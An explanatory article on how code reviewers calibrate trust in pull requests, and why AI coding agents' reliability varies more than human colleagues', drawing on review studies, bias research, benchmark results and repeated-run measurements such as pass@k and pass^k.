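# Reviewing AI-written pull requests: reviewer trust and uneven quality

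## What does a reviewer decide, and how does knowing the author help?

Code review is the inspection of a change to a program by developers other than the one who wrote it. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) note in *Modern Code Review*, a study of the practice at Google, that it has become the norm in both open-source and industrial projects. Developers usually submit their work for review as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before anyone merges it into the project. For most of the practice's history, people both wrote and reviewed pull requests, but AI coding agents can now write them too. An agent is an AI system that reads a code repository (the store of a project's files and their history), edits files, runs commands and can open pull requests. An AI-written pull request is one whose code came mainly from an AI system, whoever submitted it.

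Reviewers decide how carefully to read a change by its size, what it touches and, to a considerable extent, who wrote it. After working with a colleague for three years, a reviewer has a fair idea of how often that colleague makes mistakes, and in what sort of work. This habit is harder to apply to AI-written changes, and understanding how it works between people helps explain why.

### From proposed change to merge

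Suppose discount codes in a British web shop expire an hour early all summer. A developer, Ruth, finds that a function compares the expiry time, which the database stores in universal time, with the server's local clock. She fixes the function on her own machine, adds a test and opens a pull request. Her reviewer, Tom, sees a short description of the problem and, below it, the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change removes and adds. Ruth's diff removes six lines and adds fourteen across two files.

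Opening the pull request also starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. A server builds the shop with Ruth's lines in it, runs the project's tests and marks the pull request green or red. *Uncovering the Benefits and Challenges of Continuous Integration Practices* (2021), a study of three organisations, describes such checks on the developer's machine, on the pull request before the merge, on the main line after it, and again before a release. A green mark means that the existing tests still pass. If none of them covers a code that expires exactly at midnight, the mark doesn't show whether the shop handles that case correctly.

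Tom is reviewing this pull request because he is the code owner of the pricing files, which means the project lists him as responsible for them. On GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, this list is a plain text file that matches file names to people or teams. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) explains that the platform asks the owner for a review whenever a pull request changes a matching file. Administrators can also require the owner's approval before merging, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. Google works similarly. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, reports that an author who does not own the code must find a reviewer who does.

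Tom reads the diff and comments on one line, asking whether a code valid "until 30 June" should still work half a minute before midnight on that day. Ruth replies that it should, finds that it doesn't, fixes it and adds a second test. CI runs again. Tom then approves the change, which reviewers at Google and many other places do by writing LGTM ("looks good to me"), and Ruth merges it into the main line.

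Tom had to decide whether to approve the pull request, ask for changes or reject it. Before that, he had to decide how long to spend reading it, though the page doesn't show this choice. He could have glanced at twenty lines and a green check mark and approved within a minute, or spent half an hour tracing every other place that calls the function. Knowing the author mostly affects how long a reviewer decides to read.

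### What review is for, and why attention runs short

Code review grew out of the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976, which involved planning, preparation, a meeting and follow-up. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that argues for giving up human inspection, estimates that they took up to three percent of total project effort. The programmer Kent Beck recalls in *Party of One for Code Review!* that hardly anyone did them, though a maker of review software sponsored his newsletter when he wrote this. The lighter habit of asking a colleague to look before the merge survived. Beck gives the usual reasons for it: spreading knowledge across the team, catching bugs before they reach others, keeping the code in shared ownership and holding to common standards.

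Finding defects was the main motive for code review in a Microsoft survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers, according to *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025). But when Bird and Bacchelli classified hundreds of review comments from Microsoft teams in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), they found that reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. According to *The End of Code Review*, most of the comments were style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent. It also cites Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft do not catch deep logic faults. *The End of Code Review* selects evidence to support its case, but Bird and Bacchelli themselves found the gap between motive and outcome.

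If an ordinary review catches few deep faults, then much of the assurance behind merged code comes from the author having got it right, and the reviewer's opinion of the author matters more than the approval mark suggests. The other benefits of review depend less on a close reading. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists team awareness and a record of the reasons for a change among them, and Tom gets both from a fairly light reading. He now knows that the discount code runs on universal time, and why.

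Reviewers rarely read deeply because they have little time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that most reviews at Google took less than five minutes of active work, and that 55% of the cases they studied had a single reviewer. Beck admits that he has approved changes without understanding them because he had his own work to do, and that he felt both relief and unease when others did the same for him. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call reviewer attention "a limited project resource" in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners on AI-written pull requests. If Tom spends longer on Ruth's twenty lines, he has less time for somebody else's rewrite of the payment system. To catch the most harm in the hour he has, he must read most carefully where faults are likely and would do serious damage, so he needs some idea of how likely they are before he starts.

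### How a reviewer gets to know a colleague

Part of that idea comes from past changes. Tom has reviewed dozens of Ruth's pull requests. He remembers the ones he had to send back and any escaped defects, which are faults that pass review and are found only after merging. He also knows which parts of the system she understands. Ruth wrote half of the pricing code, so when she changes it she probably knows what else depends on it, but in the warehouse module she would be guessing.

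A reviewer also learns from how Ruth answers questions. An author who can explain at once why the comparison uses universal time has evidently thought about it, but the reviewer goes back to the diff if the reply is vague. Perhaps most usefully, a colleague learns what kinds of mistakes she tends to make. Ruth's logic is usually sound, but she makes mistakes at boundaries, especially in dates. Tom knew this, so he asked about midnight and could find the likely problem without distrusting the whole change.

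Together these make up an author's reliability profile, which describes how often their changes are wrong and in which kinds of work. Trust calibration means matching one's trust in a change to how reliable it is. Reviewers who trust a change too much let faults through, and those who trust it too little waste hours on sound code.

Project maintainers on GitHub do something similar with contributors they don't know, but with less information. They look at a contributor's accepted work and at signs of reputation such as followers, according to the research that *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017) reviews. *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019) summarises a survey of maintainers in which some respondents even counted the contributor's reputation as part of code quality.

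In early 2019, Murphy-Hill and colleagues gave volunteers at Google a browser extension that hid the author's name in the review tool and in e-mail. Three hundred engineers reported on 5,217 reviews done this way, and a control group of 95 reported on 1,935 ordinary reviews. When asked about the main drawback, engineers complained in 111 of 233 answers that they lacked context, such as the reason for the change, its urgency, or how familiar the author was with that part of the code. The main benefit, given in 65 of 198 answers, was that they read more thoroughly because they could no longer rely on the author's expertise. One participant admitted that when the name is visible, "I'm more willing to give an LGTM to someone that I 'trust' more", even without fully understanding the change.

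So knowing the author saves time, partly because the reviewer reads less. It is harder to say whether the skipped reading would have caught anything. For reviewers with the extension, the researchers found no significant difference in how often Google later rolled changes back between the study period and the weeks before and after it. Reviewing speed did not differ significantly between the two groups either. But this was a weak test of reviewing without knowing the author, because participants correctly guessed the author in 77% of ordinary reviews, mostly from the part of the code or the nature of the change. They could usually tell which colleague's code they were reviewing even with the name hidden. In style reviews, which Google assigns at random from a queue of certified reviewers, they guessed correctly less than 5% of the time.

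### What contribution history predicted before agents

Records from before AI agents give a human baseline. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) has the largest set, with 3,347,937 closed pull requests from 11,230 GitHub projects, and fits a statistical model of which ones were merged. It reports each result as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a merge change when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. The ratio was 1.15 for the number of an author's previous pull requests and 1.29 for membership of the project's core team.

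Those figures overstate the value of a track record, because in 43.6% of the cases the submitter also closed or merged the pull request. When somebody else decided, the odds ratio for previous pull requests fell to 1.10 and the ratio for core membership to 1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Even a ratio of 1.10 would raise an 80% chance of merging to only about 81.5%. Facts about the change itself could matter much more. In projects that used CI, the share of failed builds accounted for 18% of the variance that the model explained, against less than 1% for the author's previous pull requests.

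The model may understate how much an author's history matters. Zhang and colleagues left out the share of an author's past pull requests that succeeded, the closest measure of a track record in their data, because it overlapped too strongly with core membership. A count of past pull requests is a poorer measure because it doesn't distinguish prolific authors whose work is good from those whose work is bad.

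Terrell, Kofink and colleagues (2017), in *Gender differences and bias in open source*, found a similarly small effect in about three million GitHub pull requests from 2010 to 2015. As men's experience doubled from 16 to 32 pull requests, their acceptance rate rose by 2.9%, while doubling the size of a change from 10 files to 20 lowered acceptance by 2.0%. Legay and Decan (2018), in *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, studied three large GitHub projects and also found that people who kept contributing had higher acceptance rates, and that rejection led to fewer contributions afterwards. The experienced contributors in such data are therefore partly people who improved and partly people whose early work happened to be accepted, and we can't separate the two using acceptance rates alone.

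All three studies counted merges, and none measured the quality of the merged code. They show that maintainers slightly favour contributors with a longer history, but not how far that preference is justified.

Some cues about the author do harm. Terrell and colleagues found that, among outsiders to a project, women whose profile revealed their gender had 12.0% lower acceptance than women whose profile did not. For men, the drop was 3.8%. Part of that gap came from other differences between the groups. After the researchers matched pull requests on experience, size and similar factors, men's acceptance was 1.2% higher than women's where gender was visible, and there was no significant gap where it was not. A later check on 14 datasets, *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022), found that the direction and size of the bias depended on the project. Women with gender-neutral profiles did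 better in three projects and worse in all four GitHub groups. Inside Google, the resistance that authors meet in review varies with their gender, race or ethnicity, and age. In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) estimate that the company loses more than 1,000 engineer hours a day to this.

In field data, differences in how reviewers treat junior and senior engineers may reflect differences in their code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that held the code fixed. In autumn 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four snippets, each randomly labelled as the work of a junior engineer (Level 1) or a very senior one (Principal). Under the junior label, reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality,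 less readable and less secure, and its author as less skilful. The shifts were modest, at 0.15 for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence on the researchers' standardised scales, and the number of comments did not change. At Google, senior engineers have about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones, and Butler and colleagues suggest, as a rough order of magnitude, that bias on identical code could account for a third of that difference.

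Reviewers may not notice when they use information about the author. Butler and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so. A reviewer who relies on a job title or a face is guessing about the author from a group they belong to, whereas fifty past changes are evidence about that individual.

### Turning a record into an estimate

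A small calculation with invented figures illustrates the principle for deciding how much such evidence should shift a reviewer's expectations. The principle doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Suppose about 10% of changes in Tom's team have a fault that matters. That is his starting estimate for an author he knows nothing about. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to express both the estimate and how firmly he holds it. It is a probability curve over fault rates between 0 and 1, and its two parameters, *a* and *b*, behave like counts of faulty and sound changes. Its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*), so Beta(1, 9) has an average of 1/10 and represents Tom's estimate as if he had already seen ten changes, one of them faulty.

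After *n* real changes, *k* of them faulty, the curve becomes Beta(1 + *k*, 9 + *n* − *k*), and the new estimate is (1 + *k*) / (10 + *n*).

Ruth has submitted 50 changes, and one was faulty. Her curve is Beta(2, 58) and her estimated fault rate is 2/60, or 3.3%. Owen joined recently, and three of his 10 changes were faulty. His curve is Beta(4, 16) and his estimated fault rate is 4/20, or 20%. Both estimates are closer to the team's 10% than the raw rates of 2% for Ruth and 30% for Owen. Owen's estimate moves a long way toward 10% because it is based on only ten changes. Tom is still much less certain about Owen than about Ruth. The standard deviation of Owen's curve is 8.7 percentage points, barely below the 9.0 Tom started with, while Ruth's is 2.3.

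To turn this into reading time, suppose that a skim catches none of these faults, while a close reading takes 20 minutes longer and catches 60% of them. Suppose also that each missed fault takes five hours to track down and repair. The expected saving from a close reading is then the fault rate × 0.6 × 300 minutes.

| Author | Record | Estimated fault rate | Expected saving from 20 more minutes |
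|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | none | 10% | 18 minutes |
| Ruth | 1 fault in 50 | 3.3% | 6 minutes |
| Owen | 3 faults in 10 | 20% | 36 minutes |

Close reading saves more time than it takes when an author's fault rate is above 11.1%. Owen's rate is well above that, Ruth's is well below it, and an unknown author's is just under it. The threshold is lower where an escaped fault would do more damage. If one in the payment code would take up 20 hours, spending an extra 20 minutes on Ruth's changes would save 24 minutes on average, so Tom should read her work closely there too.

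The calculation has two weaknesses. The first is that Tom counts only the faults that somebody found. If he skims Ruth's changes because he trusts her, he will miss some of her faults, and if nobody later traces them back to her, her record will look better than it should. If she had really made two faults instead of the one he knows about, the estimate would be 3/60, or 5%. Light reading therefore helps to produce the good record that justifies it, and the only way to correct for this is to read a trusted colleague's work closely from time to time.

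The other is the assumption that Ruth's next change comes from the same source as her last fifty. This is roughly true for a person, but her record is useful only if the assumption holds.

### The worker-variance problem

Even a perfect record would leave Tom unsure about the pull request in front of him, because a fault rate of 3.3% describes a long run of changes and he has to decide about one. "Worker-variance problem" has no settled definition in the research literature. Here it means the reviewer's difficulty in judging how good a particular change is likely to be when quality varies between authors and within one author's work.

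A standard identity in probability theory, the law of total variance, separates the two sources. Let *Q* be the quality of a change and *A* its author. Then

Var(*Q*) = E[Var(*Q* | *A*)] + Var(E[*Q* | *A*])

The total variance is the average variance within authors plus the variance between authors' averages. The within-author term measures how much each person's changes scatter around that person's average, and the between-author term measures how far apart those averages are. A reviewer who learns the author's name, and knows that author's average, removes the between-author variance but leaves the within-author variance unchanged.

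Most of the variance in whether changes are faulty can remain even when the reviewer knows the author. Suppose a team consists of Ruth and Owen, who write equally many changes and have true fault rates of 3.3% and 20%. If a faulty change scores 1 and a sound one 0, the variance for each author is the fault rate times one minus that rate. This gives 0.032 for Ruth and 0.160 for Owen, an average of 0.096. Their rates each lie 8.3 percentage points from the team's average of 11.7%, and the square of that distance, 0.007, is the variance between them. The total variance is therefore 0.103. Although Owen's changes are six times as likely to be faulty as Ruth's, knowing who wrote a change removes only about 7% of the variance. The author's name is still useful because it moves the estimated fault rate across the threshold at which close reading is worthwhile, but it is a poor guide to whether a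 particular change is faulty.

Teams differ in how much the quality of work varies between members, and published figures give only a hint of this variation. Among GitHub developers with at least five pull requests, Terrell and colleagues found a wide spread in personal acceptance rates; women in particular tended to cluster either above 90% or below 10%. But acceptance is only a proxy for quality, and some of the spread is luck. If each of a developer's pull requests has a 75% chance of being accepted, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that the first five will all be accepted.

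A colleague who knows more than the author's name can predict some of the within-author variance. Suppose that a tenth of Ruth's changes involve dates and that 15% of those are faulty, against 2% of everything else. Her overall rate is still 3.3%. But the discount fix changes date handling, so the right estimate for it is 15%, and by the arithmetic above Tom should read it closely even though Ruth is his most reliable author. He can learn this from her reliability profile but not from her average. In terms of the formula, he has split the variance within Ruth's work into a part that depends on the kind of task, which he can anticipate, and a part that remains.

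That last part is never zero for people. Reliability varies from day to day as well as from task to task. Ruth is less reliable after a night on call than on a quiet Tuesday, and a reviewer can't tell from her name or the subject of the change whether she was tired when she wrote the code. The studies above compared different authors or different labels, and none measured how much one developer varies over a week. An unusually curt description or a missing test in the pull request may be the only sign of a bad day. When the author is a colleague, reviewers at least know what that person's descriptions usually look like.

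## Why does an AI contributor lack a colleague's stable reliability?

Tom's estimate of Ruth's work depends on her next change coming from much the same source as her last fifty. If a coding agent wrote some of the shop's pull requests, Tom could count its faults and apply the same formula, but he would learn less from the result. The agent may be better than Ruth on average, but what goes by its name is less constant than a person, and several cues that helped Tom judge Ruth's work don't mean the same thing in the agent's.

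### One name covers many authors

A coding agent consists of a language model, which generates the code, and a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Suppose Ruth and Owen both use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ruth runs the newest model, points it to the pricing tests and tells it to write a failing test before it changes anything. Owen runs a cheaper model and types "fix expired discounts". Tom, who reviews their pull requests, sees the same agent's name on both. If 4% of Ruth's changes and 24% of Owen's are faulty, and each submits half of the total, the agent's overall fault rate will settle at 14%, which matches neither person's rate. In the variance formula, the differences between set-ups now count as within-author variance, which knowing the agent's name can't remove.

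The model version seems to matter more than the harness. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 agents on the same 500 bug reports from Python projects. Within one harness, success rates differed by up to 51.5 percentage points depending on the model. Changing the harness made a difference of 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 3.8 for its successor Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three newer models in three harnesses and found that the model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, and the harness 0.3%. The task itself explained 32%, and most of the remaining variance was not explained by any of the three.

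But success rates can hide differences that a reviewer would notice. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of these differences could be due to chance. But they classified 14 of the 100 OpenHands-SDK runs as ending with a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the runs in the other two harnesses. Goose, one of those two, tended to stop when it was stuck. Tom never sees runs where the agent gives up, so the harness can change how much of the work he reviews is faulty while barely changing how many tasks the agent solves.

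Reliability also depends on what the model has in view, at least when room for text is limited. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model fixed and limited how much text it could hold at once. When the harness shortened old tool output and responded to stalled work, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

None of these experiments varied the operator, the person who instructs the agent. The evidence on the operator's effect is testimony from people like Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), he says that he starts every session by telling the agent how to run the tests and to write new ones first, and that this greatly improves the chance of getting code that works.

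### An agent may not remember the last review

Tom asked Ruth about midnight once, and she will probably think of it next time. But an agent that he corrects on Tuesday for comparing universal time with the local clock may repeat the mistake on Thursday in the gift voucher code. GitHub (2026) said it built a memory for its Copilot agents because without one, each session starts from scratch. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes.

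Teams can repair part of this by writing the lessons down. Many projects keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which the harness gives to the model when a session starts. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written one. With the developers' files, success rose by an average of 2.4%, which could be chance. Files that the agents generated themselves didn't help, and both kinds raised costs. But the agents did follow the instructions, so a line telling them to compare expiry times in universal time would probably work. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend the files for specific conventions like this one.

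Memory features record lessons automatically. GitHub's version, released in January 2026, stores facts about a repository, checks them against the current code before using them, and shares them between the coding agent and Copilot's code reviewer. It deletes them after 28 days, so a lesson from June's discount codes could be gone by an August sale.

Good notes from one session can greatly improve an agent's work in the next. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Stratum*, had one model investigate eight real bugs and leave notes, then gave a smaller model the same symptoms in a fresh session. The smaller model named the right file in 21 of 24 trials with the notes and in 6 of 24 without them. Both sessions concerned the same bug, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a lesson about discount codes would carry over to vouchers. Sehgal and colleagues also warn that a wrong note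 can spoil later sessions. Because notes change what an agent does, Tom's count of its faults last month doesn't fully describe the agent with this month's notes.

### Its difficulties are not a person's difficulties

Tom learned from working with people which changes are difficult. A three-line fix in familiar code seems safe to him, so he saves his attention for the large rewrite.

One of the tasks that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied shows how this can mislead Tom. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens and keeps the original value separately. But it saved the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reloaded it, from 200 to 400 to 800 dots per inch. The correct fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving, and human annotators estimated that it would take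 less than 15 minutes. None of the 19 agents solved it. The agent that came closest found the right file and traced the doubling, but edited four display files to prevent it. All the agents also failed eleven other tasks that needed only small fixes. In 10 of the 12 cases, Mehtiyev and Assunção blame poor judgement about where the fix belonged or how far it should reach. The patches compiled and passed the agents' own tests, so they would have looked fine to Tom.

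Those models are now several generations old, and each agent had only one attempt per task. Some apparent blind spots also come from faults in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions for 27 tasks in a newer test set, including 18 that no agent they tried had solved. After the corrections, all the leading systems solved 15.

Better models are still uneven, though. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about 100 expert-written tasks, with five attempts at each. The scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. On 14 tasks their scores differed by 40 points or more, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Tom therefore can't replace his human scale of difficulty with a single machine one, because he would need a different scale for each model.

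### Polish no longer shows care

When Ruth has been on call all night, she writes a curt description and forgets a test, so Tom reads her pull request more closely. Voss's essay on what approvals mean, *The Merge Is the Signature*, describes reviewing as looking for such clues. A vague variable name suggests that the author was unsure what the variable held, and a forgotten case shows what the author was thinking about instead. Voss argues, from a practitioner's observation rather than measurement, that generated code lacks these clues because it reads just as confidently where it is wrong.

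*Coding LLMs* (2025), a developer's blog post, describes asking Claude how to hide a record's list of batteries whenever another field marked the system as having none. One suggestion hid the list but broke any code that added a battery before updating that field. Claude's answer ended with a warning that the code might not work as intended. The developer could read this warning because it appeared in a chat, but an agent writing straight into a file might have left only the tidy code.

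Tests and documentation used to be evidence of care because they took effort. Suppose that half of all authors are careful, and that 80% of careful authors and 20% of careless ones supplied full tests and a clear description. Out of 100 authors, 40 careful and 10 careless ones would have supplied both, so an author who did so had an 80% chance of being careful. But if agents supply both for 95% of each group, that chance is only 50%, the same as for any author.

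Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, describes the same loss for whole projects. He can now produce a repository with a hundred commits, a beautiful readme and comprehensive tests in half an hour. Even with his own projects, he can't tell by looking whether such a repository is as good as one somebody laboured over. He now gives more weight to whether somebody has used the software, for instance every day for two weeks.

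The tests are still useful. One that tries a discount code just before midnight will catch that fault no matter who wrote the test. But Tom can no longer infer from the number of tests that the author thought carefully about everything else.

### An agent cannot answer for its work

Unlike an AI agent, which has no reputation to lose, Ruth has personal reasons to get the discount fix right. If the fix fails during a sale, colleagues will ask her what happened, she may have to repair it at night, and Tom will read her next change more closely.

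Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a model that writes a division by zero into a student enrolment program. A developer skims the change and approves it, and later a student can't enrol. The model wrote the expression, but working out who is responsible means examining the developer's review, the release process and the organisation that runs the service. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) argues more generally that tools "cannot themselves bear responsibility" and that developers remain formally accountable.

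It is less clear which developer that should be. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the person who prompted the agent, the person who submitted the change and the project's maintainer as candidates. Armin Ronacher, for example, treats every line as his own responsibility even when an agent wrote it, according to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). An operator like him has the incentive to be careful that the agent lacks, but Tom may be unable to tell his pull requests from those of an operator who lacks that incentive and forwards the output unread.

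### One weakness can recur across many changes

When Ruth misunderstands a date, the damage is limited to her own changes, but if the whole team uses the same model, the same misunderstanding can appear in pricing, vouchers and the warehouse at once.

People also share blind spots. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program and found that their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents from several vendors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs. About 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

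Much of the overlap came from one geometry problem. Under part of the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. Such a program would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in agents from more than one vendor.

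Solutions from a single model seem to share more failures than solutions from different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 contest-style problems and simulated majority votes among the solutions. Five-version votes achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but votes among solutions from a single model achieved less than 30%. The experiment doesn't show that agents share more blind spots than people do.

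For a team, shared faults change the spread more than the average. If *n* changes each have a fault rate *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance of the number of faulty changes is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

In 100 changes at Ruth's rate of 3.3%, Tom should expect 3.3 faults. The standard deviation is 1.8 if the faults are independent, but 5.9 if their correlation *ρ* is only 0.1. With the same average, Tom can therefore see a long clean spell followed by a batch of changes that all mishandle time zones. But once he has found one such fault, he knows what to look for in the others.

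### Willison's comparison with another team's service

In a May 2026 post, Willison described realising that he had stopped reviewing every line his agents wrote, even for production software. He had always separated "vibe coding", in which a person asks for a program without looking at its code, from "agentic engineering", in which a professional uses agents but still takes care of security, maintenance and performance. He considers vibe coding fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner. If he asks Claude Code for a simple web service that runs a database query and returns the results, he is sure that it will do the job properly and add tests and documentation. But he felt guilty, and wondered whether it was responsible to use code in production that he hadn't reviewed.

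One developer finds it helpful to remember his time as an engineering manager at larger organisations. If another team gave him a service for resizing images, he would read the documentation, start using it, and look at the code only if he ran into problems. He is starting to treat agents the same way, but it still makes him uncomfortable. People are accountable for what they do, and a team that has built good software has a professional reputation to protect. Claude Code has no such reputation, although it keeps doing straightforward things correctly and in the style he likes.

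The agent's success also worries him. He sees an element of the normalisation of deviance in it, where people accept a risky shortcut because it has done no harm so far. Each time unreviewed code turns out to be right, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

His comparison is also weak because other teams have usually been using an image-resizing service for some time and have found many of its faults, whereas nobody has used a service that an agent wrote this morning. A run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent with a fault rate of 6% would still produce 50 sound changes in a row about one time in twenty. And if nobody read those 50 changes, we know only that nobody has found a fault yet.

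### What predictability and testing can repair

Willison's confidence in routine work also counts against the claim that agents are simply erratic. At the Pragmatic Summit in February, he said that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model he trusted with classes of problems he had already seen it tackle. Benchmark results support him on well-defined tasks. In *SWE-AGI* (2026), which has agents build software from specifications, four leading agents each solved all six easy tasks, but only one to five of the eight hard ones. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of their 642 repaired tasks (99.4%).

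Agents can also be easier to study than colleagues. A team can have an agent fix the discount bug fifty times, each time with no memory of the last attempt, then change the model or the instructions and compare the results. Tom can't do this with Ruth, so he has to judge her on whatever work happened to come up. Dan and colleagues recorded 5,778 runs in their comparison of models and harnesses. They suggest using a fixed set of solvable tasks as a regression test, so that a team investigates when an agent fails a task that all recent systems can do.

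But such tests only show how an agent performs in the set-up and on the kind of work that a team has tried. Dan and colleagues' tasks had carefully repaired instructions, and the original fixes were public before the models came out, so the models may have memorised some of them. On 20 of the about 100 expert-written tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, the two leading models both scored below 60%. An agent can be very predictable on a familiar kind of task in a fixed set-up, but reviewers can't assume that an agent with the same name will be as reliable elsewhere.

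### Variance and accountability

Changing set-ups, missing memory, uneven ability and shared blind spots make the quality of an AI contributor's work differ from one change to the next, or make many changes fail together. Teams can reduce these problems by keeping the set-up constant, writing down lessons and testing the agent on their own kind of work. Polish makes the variation harder for a reviewer to see, though it doesn't increase it.

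Reputation matters partly because the fear of losing it makes people more careful, and so makes their work more consistent. An agent that is reliable for other reasons doesn't need that fear. But accountability also means explaining decisions, repairing damage and bearing the consequences, and a high success rate provides none of these. If only one in a thousand of an agent's routine changes were faulty, Tom could reasonably skim them all, but the customers harmed by the faulty one would still need a person to answer for it. Nor does accountability guarantee reliability, since Owen is fully accountable for his work and three of his first ten changes were faulty.

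Willison's trust in routine code and his worry about the normalisation of deviance both concern variance, or how well past successes predict the next change. His guilt about unreviewed production code concerns accountability, and more successes won't remove it. An operator can take on that accountability, as Ronacher does. If Ruth submits an agent's change under her own name, Tom knows whom to ask about it, but her record of one fault in fifty comes from code she wrote herself.

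## How much does an agent's work vary when it is measured?

To decide how closely to read an agent's change, Tom needs to know how consistent the agent is. Researchers measure this by giving it the same task many times, each time in a fresh session. Differences between the results are called run-to-run variation. If the variation is small, Tom can learn which kinds of work the agent gets right. He can't predict the result from the task alone if the agent succeeds in one run and fails in another with the same set-up.

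### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

Suppose the shop tries two agents on 100 tasks. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task, and each attempt is independent. The second always solves the same 80 tasks and never the other 20. After one run each, both have solved about 80 tasks, so Tom can't tell them apart.

Two measures of repeated attempts separate them. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, then for that task

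pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, the first agent has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, but a pass^5 of only 0.8⁵, or 0.33. For the second agent *p* is 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on 20, so both measures are 0.8.

Tom could learn to predict only the second agent's failures. If all 20 involve time zones, he can read its date changes closely and skim the rest. He can learn that a fifth of the first agent's changes are faulty, but the task won't help him guess which ones. Using the variance formula with the task in place of the author, both agents have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This variance is entirely between runs of the same task for the first agent and entirely between tasks for the second.

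Even the second agent would be hard to predict if its 20 failures had nothing visible in common. Tom will probably never see the same task twice, so he has to recognise the kind of task. He could therefore anticipate at most the variance between tasks, and perhaps much less.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises teams to choose between the two measures based on what a failure would mean in use. If the shop runs an agent five times and its tests can pick out a correct fix, the relevant figure is pass@5, but if every run becomes a pull request in Tom's queue, it is pass^5.

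Researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*). One failure in ten runs lowers the estimated pass^5 from 1 to 0.5, because half of the possible groups of five (126 of 252) include the failed run.

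### What happened when researchers repeated the runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated runs. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects that uses automated tests to decide whether a fix works. It tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, in two harnesses and at two randomness settings. Each combination ran ten times on every issue, for 60,000 runs in total.

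DeepSWE-preview, in one of the harnesses, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the share solved in all five, was 15.5%. The stronger Devstral-2, in the other harness, averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Its pass^5 would have been about 10% if it had been equally likely to solve every task, and 63.5% if it had always solved the same ones. The actual figure is much closer to what a fully consistent agent would score. Even so, in five runs Devstral-2 would solve about 27% of the tasks at least once but not every time, compared with about 37% for DeepSWE-preview.

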